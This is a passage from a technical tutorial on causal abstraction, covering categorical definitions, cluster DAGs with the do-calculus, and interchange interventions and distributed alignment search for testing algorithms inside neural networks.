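| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Let τ merge 1 and 2 into a single value for both variables. As a matrix, τ has the rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The proposed high-level matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). With inputs as rows, the check is

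```
0.5 0.3 0.2     1 0       0.8 0.2       1 0
0.1 0.7 0.2  ×  1 0   =   0.8 0.2   =   1 0  ×  0.8 0.2
0.2 0.2 0.6     0 1       0.4 0.6       0 1     0.4 0.6
```

Running the low-level mechanism and then merging (the left side) gives exactly the same result as merging and then running the high-level mechanism (the right side). The values 1 and 2 of X have quite different effects on Y, since the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5 under one value and 0.1 under the other, but the merged description of Y no longer contains that difference.

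No other pair can be merged. Merging 2 and 3 fails because Y = 1 has probability 0.1 after X = 2 and 0.2 after X = 3, and a high-level row can contain only one of these numbers. Merging 1 and 3 fails in the same way for Y = 2, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2.

If we add a variable Z that depends on Y through the same matrix, the probabilities of its three values are 0.32, 0.40 and 0.28 starting from X = 1, and 0.16, 0.56 and 0.28 starting from X = 2. Merging the first two values gives 0.72 and 0.28 in both cases. The high-level model also gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 for the merged value. We don't need to check this separately, because it follows from the agreement of the single box.

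### Models and their queries

Most definitions of abstraction don't require τ to commute with every box. They compare the results of certain interventions, not the individual mechanisms. Lorenz and Tull therefore give each model a list of components, which for a causal model are the mechanisms, and a list of queries, which are the kinds of question people will use the model to answer. Each query has inputs and outputs, and its answer is a process, usually built by wiring components together.

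The simplest query on a causal model is for its outputs given its inputs. A Do-query removes the mechanisms of a set of variables S. Lorenz and Tull distinguish an abstract Do-query, Do(S), which leaves the wires of S open, from a concrete one, do(S = s), which inserts the value s into them. The abstract query is a single process that gives the answer for every value of S.

An interchange query uses several copies of the same model. One copy runs on a second input, and a wire carries its values for the chosen variables into the main copy at the point where that copy has been cut. A counterfactual query also uses several copies, cut in different places, but they all share one draw of the exogenous variables. In the two models of aspirin, for example, one copy runs with aspirin and one without, and both receive the same hidden coin flip for the patient. In the model where aspirin has no effect,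 the patient recovers in both copies or in neither, while in the other model the patient recovers in exactly one.

To relate a low-level and a high-level model, we first need a match between the inputs and outputs of their queries. For each high-level type X (in most examples, a variable), π(X) is a list of low-level types, and τ_X is a deterministic process from π(X) onto X. For a high-level query Q_H from X to Y and a low-level query Q_L from π(X) to π(Y), consistency then means

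τ_Y ∘ Q_L = Q_H ∘ τ_X.

### Downward and upward abstractions

The remaining choice is how to pair up the queries. In a downward abstraction, π also sends each high-level query to one low-level query, and the equation must hold for every pair. In categorical terms, π is a functor from the high-level queries to the low-level ones, and τ is a natural transformation. In an upward abstraction, the intervention map ω instead sends low-level queries to high-level ones. Some low-level queries may have no counterpart, but every high-level query must have at least one low-level query mapped to it.

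In the petition with 99 voters, the downward abstraction sends Do(G1), the query that opens the first group's count, to the query that opens the first 33 votes, which gives one equation between two processes. The upward abstraction deals with particular values, so it must match 8,589,934,592 ways of fixing those votes with 34 ways of fixing the count. In Lorenz and Tull's version, six of the high-level variables have mechanisms, including the two advertisements, so the downward form needs 64 equations, one for each subset of the six that someone might fix.

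Lorenz and Tull prove the equation for Do(G1) by redrawing the diagram. The low-level model sends one copy of each vote to the total T and another to the output. Two facts about its mechanisms are enough:

- Adding up the 99 votes and checking whether the total exceeds 49 gives the same result as counting each group, adding the counts and checking.
- In the second and third groups, running the 33 voters' mechanisms and then counting gives the same result as running the group's own high-level mechanism.

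The first fact lets us move the counting below the total, so the diagram counts each group twice, once on each copy of its votes. Since counting is deterministic, it can move below the copying and happen only once. The second fact then lets us replace the voters of groups two and three with the high-level mechanisms. The result is the high-level diagram, with the 33 opened votes passing through a counter before they enter it. If τ returned a random estimate of the count, the proof would fail at the copying step, because the two copies could receive different estimates.

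A downward abstraction yields an upward one with almost no further work. Take the equation for an abstract query and plug a low-level value s into the opened wires on both sides. On the high-level side, s passes through τ first, so the query with s plugged in corresponds to the high-level query with τ(s) plugged in. For Do-queries this gives

ω(do(π(S) = s)) = do(S = τ(s)),

which is the usual intervention map of a constructive abstraction. Because τ reaches every high-level value, ω reaches every high-level query.

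The network that adds three numbers is a counterexample to the converse. Opening both of its hidden neurons gives the output h1, whereas translating them to S = (h1 + h2)/2 and running the algorithm gives (h1 + h2)/2 + c. These functions differ, so there is no downward abstraction for that pair of neurons. But an upward abstraction exists if we restrict it to the interventions for which the algorithm always gives the right output, which are those that replace the neurons' mechanisms with h1 = s + c and h2 = s − c.

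### Which definitions the framework recovers

Lorenz and Tull show that most of the definitions in use differ only in their queries and in the direction of the pairing.

| Definition | Queries | Pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | a chosen list of interventions | upward |
| Constructive abstraction | abstract Do-queries | downward |
| Interchange abstraction | interchange queries | downward |
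| Counterfactual abstraction | counterfactual queries | downward |
| Q-τ consistency | chosen counterfactual queries with particular values | upward |
| Distributed abstraction | interventions in new coordinates | upward |

They consider the downward form more fundamental and suggest that the literature has favoured the upward form because it concentrates on particular interventions. Plugging values into each downward definition in the table gives an upward version. Exact transformations in general, and distributed abstractions, exist only in the upward form.

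Distributed abstraction covers networks in which several neurons share the work of representing several quantities. It begins with an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates on the network's variables, and then applies a constructive or interchange abstraction to the model in the new coordinates. The adding network becomes an ordinary constructive abstraction in this way. Replace h1 and h2 by

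m1 = (h1 + h2)/2 and m2 = (h1 − h2)/2.

Without intervention, m1 equals a + b, m2 equals c, and the output is m1 + m2. S now has its own group, which contains only m1, and m2 belongs to no group. To set S to 9 on the inputs (1, 2, 3), we change (m1, m2) from (3, 3) to (9, 3). In the old coordinates this is (12, 6), the setting that gave the correct output before.

Lorenz and Tull's exact transformation differs slightly from the original by Rubenstein and colleagues. It requires τ to reach every high-level state, allows interventions that replace a mechanism with any other, and drops the requirement that ω preserve order. They suggest replacing that requirement with a stronger and simpler one, that ω respect sequences of interventions. This means ω should map one intervention followed by another to their high-level counterparts in the same sequence, and map doing nothing to doing nothing.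 Constructive abstractions satisfy this automatically. The new requirement implies that ω preserves order, and it rules out the ω that mapped doing nothing to do(Y1 = 0).

### Chaining abstractions

If a model M is an abstraction of L through τ, and H is an abstraction of M through τ′, then H is an abstraction of L through τ′ ∘ τ. Rubenstein and colleagues had this result for exact transformations. In the categorical form it holds for all downward abstractions and all upward ones, and the proof takes one line:

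Q_H ∘ τ′ ∘ τ = τ′ ∘ Q_M ∘ τ = τ′ ∘ τ ∘ Q_L.

Each step applies one of the two given abstractions. The step from L to M must cover every query on M that the step from M to H relies on.

In the petition, the result depends on the three group counts only through their sum, so we can take a further step and replace them with one variable, G = G1 + G2 + G3, which runs from 0 to 99. Checking this step involves three numbers and a threshold, and the composition theorem then connects G to all 99 votes. The theorem also lets researchers establish a distributed abstraction in two parts, first changing coordinates and then grouping. It assumes that every step is exact; if steps hold only approximately, we also need a way to combine their errors.

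### Quantum circuits

Since the definitions use only processes and queries, Lorenz and Tull can also apply them to quantum circuits, in a category that contains both qubits and ordinary finite sets. Quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state, so qubits have no copying process. A general circuit is therefore not a causal model, and some queries need new definitions. One can still cut a circuit open at chosen wires and feed in another state, including the state that a second input would have produced, though the latter works only for sets of wires in which none lies downstream of another. In a hypothetical example, a quantum model predicts where a photograph was taken, supposedly by determining the weather and the type of road, then the country, then the location. Comparing outputs would test only the final prediction. An interchange query would replace the state of the qubits associated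 with the road with their state from a run on another photograph, then check whether the prediction changes as the classical explanation implies. The most demanding version uses a measurement as τ, turning the state of those qubits into a type of road, and requires agreement for every state one could feed in. Lorenz and Tull warn that imposing such constraints on a circuit might remove the quantum coherence that motivated its use.

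### Other categorical accounts

Treating abstraction as a map between structured models predates this framework. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) compares the earlier proposals on two layers, a structural layer that relates variables and arrows and a distributional layer that relates the variables' values.

In Rischel's definition, now known as α-abstraction, the modeller chooses a set of relevant low-level variables, assigns each to a high-level variable, and gives each high-level variable a function that computes its value from the low-level variables assigned to it. Every high-level variable must have at least one low-level variable assigned to it, and each of its values must correspond to some setting of those low-level variables. Constructive abstraction has the same components. Zennaro points out that, because the assignment concerns only the variables,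 it allows arrows to be missing or reversed in the high-level model. The test under interventions has to detect any such mistake.

Otsuka and Saigo (2022) do include the arrows. They require a graph homomorphism, which maps both the variables and the arrows of the low-level graph to the high-level graph, and a natural transformation between the two models. This preserves the direction of causes, but every low-level variable must map to a high-level one. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, by Englberger and Dhami, gives two simple abstractions of the chain A → B → C that the definition cannot handle. To merge the chain into one variable that holds all three values, the natural transformation would need a function from the value of A alone to the complete triple, although B and C may still vary. Leaving out B and keeping A → C would require dropping a variable, which a homomorphism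 cannot do. Lorenz and Tull likewise consider the definition better suited to equivalent models than to real abstraction.

Englberger and Dhami avoid both problems by reversing the map between graphs. Each high-level variable maps to a list of low-level variables, and each high-level mechanism maps to a low-level diagram. Low-level variables that are merged share a list, and those that the high-level model omits are on no list. Their τ still maps low-level values to high-level values. Lorenz and Tull independently arrived at the same arrangement in their downward abstraction, except that its functor acts on queries.

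Lorenz and Tull found an error in Englberger and Dhami's argument that their own definition is equivalent to constructive abstraction. The argument assumes that only one diagram leads from any set of variables to any other if each box appears at most once. But in a model with a single arrow, X → Y, two such diagrams lead from X to Y. One feeds the given value of X into the mechanism for Y. The other discards that value, draws a new one from X's own mechanism and feeds that in. Lorenz and Tull correct the definition by keeping only the diagrams that represent interventions. The corrected definition is stricter than constructive abstraction because it requires both the individual mechanisms and the results of interventions to match.

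Englberger and Dhami also reverse the natural transformation, so that it goes from high-level values to distributions over low-level values. The reversed condition lets us merge values that a variable's causes affect in the same way, whereas the usual one lets us merge values that have the same effects. In the voter example, suppose each advertisement multiplies every voter's odds of voting yes by the same factor, though some voters were more favourable from the start. Once we know the number of yes votes in the group, knowing the advertisements doesn't help us work out who cast them, so the count records everything that the advertisements changed. The reversed condition therefore lets us replace the individual votes with their count, even though the voters have different probabilities of voting yes.

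The three-state matrix satisfies the usual condition whatever the distribution of X, but it rarely satisfies the reversed one. When X = 3, the values 1 and 2 of Y are equally likely. When X has the merged value "1 or 2", they are equally likely only if X = 1 is three times as probable as X = 2. With any other ratio, the low-level value of Y gives information about X that the merged value of Y does not, provided that both merged values of X can occur. A high-level model that is right about the effects of X can therefore be wrong about how X affects the probabilities of the low-level values within each merged value of Y.

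### Overlapping concepts and the conjecture about strong abstraction

Under a strict functor, the joint values of two variables are pairs of their separate values. Englberger and Dhami relax this requirement to describe concepts that do not line up with individual neurons. If two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions in the activations of two neurons, a rotation still matches each pair of concept values with exactly one pair of activations. A strong functor allows invertible conversions like this one.

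Networks may also represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, three concepts might correspond to three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any three concept values determine a point in the plane, but different values can give the same point. Setting all three concepts to 1 gives the same point as setting them all to 0, because the three directions cancel. A lax functor can describe this case because it requires only a one-way conversion from separate concept values to a joint state.

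Englberger and Dhami use lax functors to interpret sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. On their account, training a sparse autoencoder amounts to searching for a natural transformation from a lax functor to a strict functor that gives each concept its own variable. The restriction to a few active features is essential. In the example with three directions, the point determines the concept values if at most one concept is active and its value is positive, but not if all three can take any value.

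They also offer both kinds of overlap as counterexamples to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive apart from technical exceptions, since τ does not split into one function for each separate group of neurons in either case. However, the examples do not seem to meet the definition of strong abstraction that the conjecture uses. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule for deriving ω from τ, fixing one neuron in the rotated example restricts the two concepts to a slanted line of combinations, which matches no high-level intervention. Fixing both neurons sets both concepts, so no low-level intervention sets one concept alone, although a strong abstraction requires one that does. In the example with three directions, a linear τ from the plane can reach only a plane of concept values, but the definition requires it to reach every combination of values.

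Lorenz and Tull trace the disagreement to which low-level interventions are allowed. Their own definition of strong abstraction admits the rotated network because it allows interventions on combinations of neurons. They find that if interventions can only set variables to fixed values, a strong abstraction in their sense amounts to dividing the low-level variables into groups. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because their definition differs from Beckers and Halpern's in other ways.

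### What changes and what stays the same

The categorical form is mainly useful to people who prove general results about abstraction. They can prove once that abstractions compose, or that an abstract query implies all its concrete versions, and apply the result to interventions, interchanges and counterfactuals. They can also replace FStoch with another Markov category, such as one for continuous probabilities or one for ordinary functions. The latter suits a neural network with real-valued activations and no internal randomness.

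The diagrams do not change the equations to check for a particular network and algorithm, and they supply neither the queries nor τ. Lorenz and Tull's framework also assumes that models have no causal loops and that the equations hold exactly. They leave cyclic models and approximate equations to future work.

A poor choice of queries can still make one system count as an abstraction of an unrelated one. The election has enough conceivable states for τ to cover all of the gas grill's. The grill is therefore an upward abstraction of the election even under the empty match, which has one possible outcome for each system and no interventions.

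## Checking mechanisms and causal graphs, not only the results of interventions

A constructive abstraction compares what two models do under each intervention. It does not identify which part of the low-level model implements a particular high-level mechanism, and there may be no such part. Someone who claims that a network carries out an algorithm may mean something stronger, that identifiable neurons perform each step.

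### Matching each mechanism to a piece of the low-level model

Lorenz and Tull call the stronger relation a component-level abstraction. It assigns to each high-level component c, leading from X to Y, a diagram π(c) built from low-level components, and it requires

τ_Y ∘ π(c) = c ∘ τ_X.

This is the consistency condition applied to a single component. In addition, replacing every component in the diagram of a high-level query with its piece must give the diagram of the corresponding low-level query. A different diagram that produces the same numbers is not enough.

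In the simplest case, which Lorenz and Tull call strict, τ changes nothing and each high-level component equals the corresponding piece of the low-level model. Implementing each mechanism of a causal model as a small neural network is a strict component-level abstraction, and so is building a quantum circuit from the gates available on a particular machine.

A mechanism-level abstraction is a constructive abstraction that extends to the mechanisms in this way. The petition with 99 voters is an example. The piece for the first group's count consists of the 33 voters' mechanisms side by side, and the piece for the result is the mechanism that computes the total. Only six equations need checking, one for each high-level mechanism, instead of the 64 that the constructive abstraction needed.

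### Which variables a mechanism needs

Whether the pieces exist depends only on the low-level graph and on how we group its variables. Let π(X) be the low-level group of a high-level variable X, and Pa(X) the parents of X. Lorenz and Tull define

α(X) = all low-level variables with a directed path to π(X) that does not pass through π(Pa(X)).

This set includes π(X). Its other members are low-level variables that influence X's group along paths that don't pass through the groups of X's parents, so the piece for X must also contain these variables' mechanisms.

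The network that adds three numbers is an example, once we replace its two hidden neurons with the coordinates m1 = a + b and m2 = c. The algorithm computes S = a + b and then S + c.

| High-level variable | Its group | α | Piece of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | m1 | m1 | compute m1 from a and b |
| Output | output | output, m2 | copy c into m2, then add m1 and m2 |

The output's piece, α(Output), must include m2, although m2 belongs to no group. It excludes the inputs a and b because they affect the output only through m1, which is the group for the output's parent S. It also excludes the input c because c is itself a parent of the output in the algorithm.

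Three conditions on the grouping matter:

- It is simple if α(X) never contains a member of another variable's group.
- It is extra-simple if α(X) and α(Y) have no member in common for any two different variables X and Y.
- It is full if, whenever Y is a parent of X and not an input, every variable in Y's group has a directed path to X's group.

Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction extends to the mechanisms exactly when its grouping meets the condition for the kind of diagram in use. The theorem assumes that every high-level variable except the inputs is an output of the model.

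| Rules for redrawing diagrams | Condition on the grouping |
|---|---|
| Every mechanism may move past copying and discarding (Cartesian) | simple |
| Every mechanism may move past discarding only (Markov) | extra-simple |
| Neither | extra-simple and full |

The Cartesian rules suit deterministic models such as neural networks, and the Markov rules suit probabilistic models. Without the discard rule, a low-level variable that influences nothing further leaves an unused box in the diagram that cannot be removed. Fullness prevents such boxes from appearing.

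### Two small examples

Suppose the low-level model computes Z from W, and then computes both X and Y from Z. The high-level model omits Z and computes X and Y directly from W. For instance, with Z = 2W, X = Z + 1 and Y = Z − 1, the high-level mechanisms are X = 2W + 1 and Y = 2W − 1. The two models agree under every intervention on X and Y. But α(X) is {X, Z} and α(Y) is {Y, Z}, so the grouping is simple without being extra-simple. Translating the high-level diagram piece by piece uses the mechanism for Z, here called e, twice:

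```
  Low-level model        Translated high-level model

    X       Y                 X         Y
    |       |                 |         |
   [c]     [d]               [c]       [d]
    |       |                 |         |
    +---+---+                [e]       [e]
        |                     |         |
       [e]                    +----+----+
        |                          |
        W                          W
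```

If e is deterministic, running it twice on the same input gives the same value both times, and the Cartesian rules turn one diagram into the other. The Markov rules do not, because they must also hold when e is random. If e were random, X and Y would depend on the same random draw in the low-level model but on separate draws in the high-level one, so the constructive abstraction would fail too. Keeping Z as a high-level variable makes the grouping extra-simple.

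Lorenz and Tull's other example never qualifies, whichever rules we use. The low-level model has an input X and two pairs of variables, (Y1, Y2) and (Z1, Z2), which the high-level model merges into Y and Z. The high-level Y has no parents, although X influences its group. We can let Y2 = X and Y1 = X + N, where N is a coin toss with value 0 or 1, and let Z1 and Z2 copy Y1 and Y2. If τ subtracts the second variable in each pair from the first, X cancels. The high-level Y then equals N, Z copies Y, and the models agree under every intervention. For example, setting (Y1, Y2) to (7, 4) makes the difference between Z1 and Z2 equal to 3, just as do(Y = 3) makes Z = 3.

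The high-level mechanism for Y takes no input, so the corresponding low-level piece would have to produce Y1 and Y2 without input. No low-level diagram has this shape, because Y1 and Y2 both depend on X, and X is an input with no mechanism to include in the piece. We could allow for such a diagram by drawing an arrow from X to Y in the high-level graph, but X would then be Y's only parent and have no effect on it.

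### Specifying an abstraction without interventions

Under the Markov rules, one need only give a low-level piece for every high-level mechanism and a τ that satisfies the equation for each. One then replaces every mechanism in the complete high-level diagram with its piece and checks that the result is a proper low-level diagram, in which no mechanism appears twice, and inputs correspond to inputs and outputs to outputs. Neither step involves an intervention. Agreement under interventions follows because cutting a mechanism out of the high-level diagram corresponds to cutting its piece out of the low-level diagram. No low-level mechanism belongs to two pieces, so the other pieces stay intact and their equations still hold.

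Ordinary test cases still cannot establish an abstraction, because the equation for a mechanism has to hold for every value of its parents, including combinations that never occur when the model runs undisturbed. Someone who can read the mechanisms can check these combinations by calculation. Without that access, the only way to check them is to run the model and intervene to produce them.

Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice extend to the mechanisms, and whether every good abstraction should. The main examples in Beckers and Halpern's paper do extend. Abstractions of trained neural networks may be harder to extend. Suppose the inputs of an algorithm affect its output only through S, and a few neurons in one layer form the group for S. The other neurons in that layer usually connect the inputs to the output as well, so α(Output) contains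 the inputs and the grouping is not simple. If the contributions of these other neurons cancelled exactly, the constructive abstraction would hold but would not extend to the mechanisms. The conditions also don't depend on the strength of a connection, so a single tiny weight can violate them.

### Deleting and merging variables in a graph

One can also start from the causal graph and ask which coarser graphs are legitimate before choosing any mechanisms. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami allow two operations, as long as the graph that results has no cycles:

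- Delete a variable and draw an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children. The variable must not have arrows to two different variables.
- Merge two variables into one, which takes over all the arrows into and out of both.

In the gas grill, we can delete the gas level, which leaves Flame = Gas connected × Gas knob × Igniter. We cannot merge the knob with the flame while keeping the gas level separate, because the knob influences the gas level, which influences the flame, so the merged variable and the gas level would cause each other.

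The restriction on deletion keeps common causes in the graph. If we deleted the common cause in the earlier smoking example, only the arrow from smoking to cancer would remain. A model with that graph, fitted to the observed frequencies, predicts that 36 percent of people would get cancer if everyone were made to smoke, but the correct figure is 30 percent.

Englberger and Dhami prove that these operations produce exactly the coarser graphs whose intervention diagrams all have counterparts in the original graph. Lorenz and Tull corrected Englberger and Dhami's definition of abstraction by keeping only the diagrams that represent interventions, and the proof needs the same correction. The corrected definition covers exactly the constructive abstractions whose grouping is extra-simple, whereas Englberger and Dhami had claimed that their definition covered all constructive abstractions.

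Lorenz and Tull's counterexample is the model with X, Y and Z above, but with W removed and Z fixed at one value. A high-level model in which X and Y are two separate constants agrees with it under every intervention, but the match fails the corrected definition because the translated diagram again contains the mechanism for Z twice. The graph operations also rule out the match, because Z has arrows to both X and Y. The graph operations are therefore the right test when mechanisms might involve chance, but they are too strict when a common cause is known to be deterministic and to depend only on variables that the high-level model keeps.

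### Cluster graphs

Someone with a neural network's weights can read the low-level graph from them, but researchers in medicine or economics may know only how groups of variables are related. *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to reason with such partial knowledge. The researcher divides the variables into clusters and draws an arrow from one cluster to another if any member of the first influences any member of the second. A dashed, two-headed arrow between two clusters means that some hidden variable influences members of both. If the resulting graph has no directed cycles, it is a cluster DAG.

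A cluster DAG represents every detailed graph consistent with it, whatever the arrows inside the clusters. The number of these graphs grows faster than exponentially with cluster size, so nobody can check them one by one. The aim is to draw conclusions from the cluster DAG that hold for every one of these graphs.

Anand and colleagues illustrate this with a possible causal graph for the effect of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, on stroke. The graph also contains age, blood pressure, comorbidities, medication history and sleep quality, and in it the drug affects stroke only through sleep quality. How the variables are clustered determines whether observational data are enough to compute the drug's effect.

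| Clusters | Can one compute the effect? |
|---|---|
| None (the full graph) | Yes, by adjusting for blood pressure and medication history |
| Age, blood pressure, comorbidities and medication history together | Yes, by way of sleep quality |
| Sleep quality with blood pressure; age with comorbidities | No |
| Sleep quality with blood pressure; age with comorbidities and medication history | Not a cluster DAG, because the clusters form a cycle |

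With the four patient characteristics in one cluster, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, s) P(x′),

where x is the treatment, s is sleep quality and y is stroke. The first factor gives the drug's effect on sleep. The inner sum gives the effect of sleep on stroke, averaged over people who did and did not take the drug. The formula does not use the four characteristics at all, so it is correct however they influence one another. Putting blood pressure in the same cluster as sleep quality destroys the separation on which it depends.

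### When calculations on the coarse graph hold for the fine one

Researchers derive such formulas with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain interventions. Each rule applies if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph after certain arrows are removed.

| Equation | Arrows to remove first |
|---|---|
| P(y \| do(x), z, w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | those into X |
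| P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), z, w) | those into X and out of Z |
| P(y \| do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \| do(x), w) | those into X, and into members of Z that are not ancestors of W |

The top rule drops an observation, the middle one replaces an intervention with an observation, and the bottom one drops an intervention. Y and Z are separated if X and W together block every path between them. A set of variables blocks a path if the path passes through one of them where two arrowheads do not meet. It also blocks a path if two arrowheads on the path meet at a variable, and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in the set.

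Anand and colleagues prove that if a rule applies in a cluster DAG, its equation holds for every detailed graph that fits the DAG. If the rule does not apply, it also fails to apply in at least one of those graphs. Similarly, when the standard algorithm for computing causal effects from observational data returns a formula for the cluster DAG, the formula is correct for all the detailed graphs. When the algorithm fails, no formula exists for at least one of them.

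When an effect can't be computed from the clustered graph, the reason may therefore be the clustering more than the system. Anand and colleagues give an example with two treatments, two outcomes and two background variables. Hidden causes link one background variable to the treatments and the other to the outcomes. With the full graph, the effect can be computed by adjusting for both background variables. It can't be computed once each pair is clustered, unless either the background variables or the treatments are kept separate.

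Englberger and Dhami show that the three rules also hold for graphs formed by deleting variables as well as merging them, including graphs with hidden common causes. In a string diagram, two variables are separated when removing the wires for X and W disconnects their wires. Variables that are separated in the coarse diagram are also separated in the fine one, because the translation between diagrams preserves how they are connected.

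These results concern graphs, and many models can fit the same graph. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, stress that two models can satisfy all the equations of the same cluster DAG while assigning different probabilities, so the graph does not imply that a probability in one model equals a probability in the other. They show that cluster DAGs correspond to abstractions that group variables but keep all their values distinct, and introduce a broader class, Partial Cluster DAGs, to describe more abstractions graphically.

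Total cholesterol shows why the values matter. A cluster DAG can validly group LDL and HDL into one cluster with an arrow to heart disease, and the do-calculus works for interventions that set both. But the graph does not rule out replacing the pair with its sum, even though the sum has no definite effect on heart disease.

### Clusters that form cycles

Requiring that clusters form no cycles excludes many natural groupings. For example, consumption and investment influence each other at the level of the economy, even if no chain of individual decisions loops back on itself. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement. The detailed graph must still be acyclic, which is possible as long as every cycle of clusters includes one with more than one variable. The paper's definition therefore allows the last clustering of the lisinopril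 graph.

They restate each rule of the do-calculus for such graphs and prove that their versions are sound (a rule that applies is valid in every detailed graph that fits) and atomically complete (a rule that does not apply fails in at least one of those graphs). To find a graph in which a rule fails, they look for a set of connections that would violate it, then check whether adding these connections to a standard detailed graph creates a cycle. If it does, no detailed graph that fits the clusters can contain them. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) presents a method for discovering causal structure whose last stage uses a cluster-level calculus that is also sound and atomically complete.

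The number of variables in each cluster can affect whether observational data are enough to determine a causal effect. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs* (2025) describes a case in which clusters X and Y contain one variable each, W contains two, and the arrows run from X to Y, from Y to W and from W back to X. The member of W that Y influences cannot be the one that influences X, or the variables would form a cycle. If nothing else connects them, X and Y have no common cause, and P(y | do(x)) is simply P(y | x). Someone who ignored the cluster sizes would have to allow for larger clusters, in which different members of X and Y could share a cause, and would wrongly conclude that observational data cannot determine the effect.

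## Testing a hypothesised algorithm inside a neural network

Someone who has a neural network's weights can do without cluster graphs, but still has to find out which activations, if any, play the part of an algorithm's variables. The usual test goes as follows:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model with at least one variable between its inputs and its output.
2. Choose a place in the network to look for that variable, usually one layer.
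3. Choose or learn an alignment map, φ, for the activations there, and assign some of the new coordinates to the variable. In the simplest case φ changes nothing and the variable gets a group of neurons.
4. Run matching interchange interventions on the network and the algorithm.
5. Count how often the two give the same output.

The researcher doesn't need to write down τ for the intermediate variables because, as Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction*, the translation of the inputs already determines it. τ must map the activations that occur on an input to the value that the algorithm's variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, no τ exists and the claim is false.

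### The adding network

The network that adds three numbers has hidden neurons h1 = a + b + c and h2 = a + b − c, and its output copies h1. The algorithm computes S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose both models run on a base input of (1, 2, 3), and the new value of S comes from a source input of (4, 5, 7). The algorithm uses S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so it returns 12. The network's hidden neurons (h1, h2) are (6, 0) on the base and (16, 2) on the source, and its output depends on what we copy from the source run into the base run.

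| Copied from the source | Neurons afterwards | Output | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (16, 0) | 16 | 10% |
| h2 | (6, 2) | 6 | 6.7% |
| both neurons | (16, 2) | 16 | 10% |
| m1 = (h1 + h2)/2, keeping m2 = (h1 − h2)/2 | (12, 6) | 12 | 100% |

The last column gives the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, when the bases and sources are all the inputs made of digits from 0 to 9. In general,

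IIA = (interchange interventions after which the translated network output equals the algorithm's output) / (interchange interventions run).

If the base and the source are always the same input, this is just the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Copying h1 gives the right output only when the base and the source have the same c, and copying h2 only when they have the same a + b, so a careless choice of pairs could make either neuron appear to represent S.

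The test can also reject an algorithm whose ordinary outputs match the network's. Suppose we hypothesise that the network first computes T = b + c and then adds a. The sources (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) give T the values 12 and 11, so on the base (1, 2, 3) this algorithm returns 13 and 12. But both sources give the hidden neurons the same values, 16 and 2. Whichever hidden values we copy, the two sources produce the same network output, so the algorithm fails under every alignment map. An algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step and stores the total passes, with h1 as its variable. More than one algorithm can therefore be a correct abstraction of the same network.

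### Distributed alignment search

Researchers used to look for variables by trying one group of neurons after another. This is slow, and it misses variables such as S in the adding network, which no group of neurons represents. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns φ instead. They estimated that trying every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds.

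In DAS, φ is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. The researcher decides how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. Let the columns of R be the directions assigned to one variable, and let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and the source. The interchange intervention replaces h_b with

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b).

Rᵀ extracts the variable's coordinates from the neurons, and R maps the difference back to them. All other coordinates keep their base values. In the adding network, R is the single column (1, 1)/√2. The coordinate rises from 6/√2 to 18/√2, which adds 6 to each neuron and gives (12, 6), as in the table.

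DAS finds φ by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. It repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error, called the loss. Here the loss is

Σ CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap), summed over training pairs.

CE stands for cross-entropy. When the algorithm returns one definite answer, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, and only φ changes.

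A single pair of inputs is not enough to determine φ. For the base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 7), a swap along the direction (3, −2) also gives 12. But with (2, 0, 5) as the source, the algorithm returns 5, and a swap along (1, 1) gives exactly 5, while a swap along (3, −2) gives about 8.1. Researchers therefore train φ on many pairs and measure IIA on held-out pairs. The number of held-out pairs limits how certain the score can be.

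An orthogonal map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Non-linear maps can find such variables, but a sufficiently flexible one can also fit algorithms that the network does not use.

### Two early experiments

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is True if w = x and y = z, or if neither equality holds. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. They trained a small three-layer network until it was always right, even on objects that were not in its training data. They then compared algorithms that solve the task using different intermediate variables.

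| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether w = x, and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| which object w is | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

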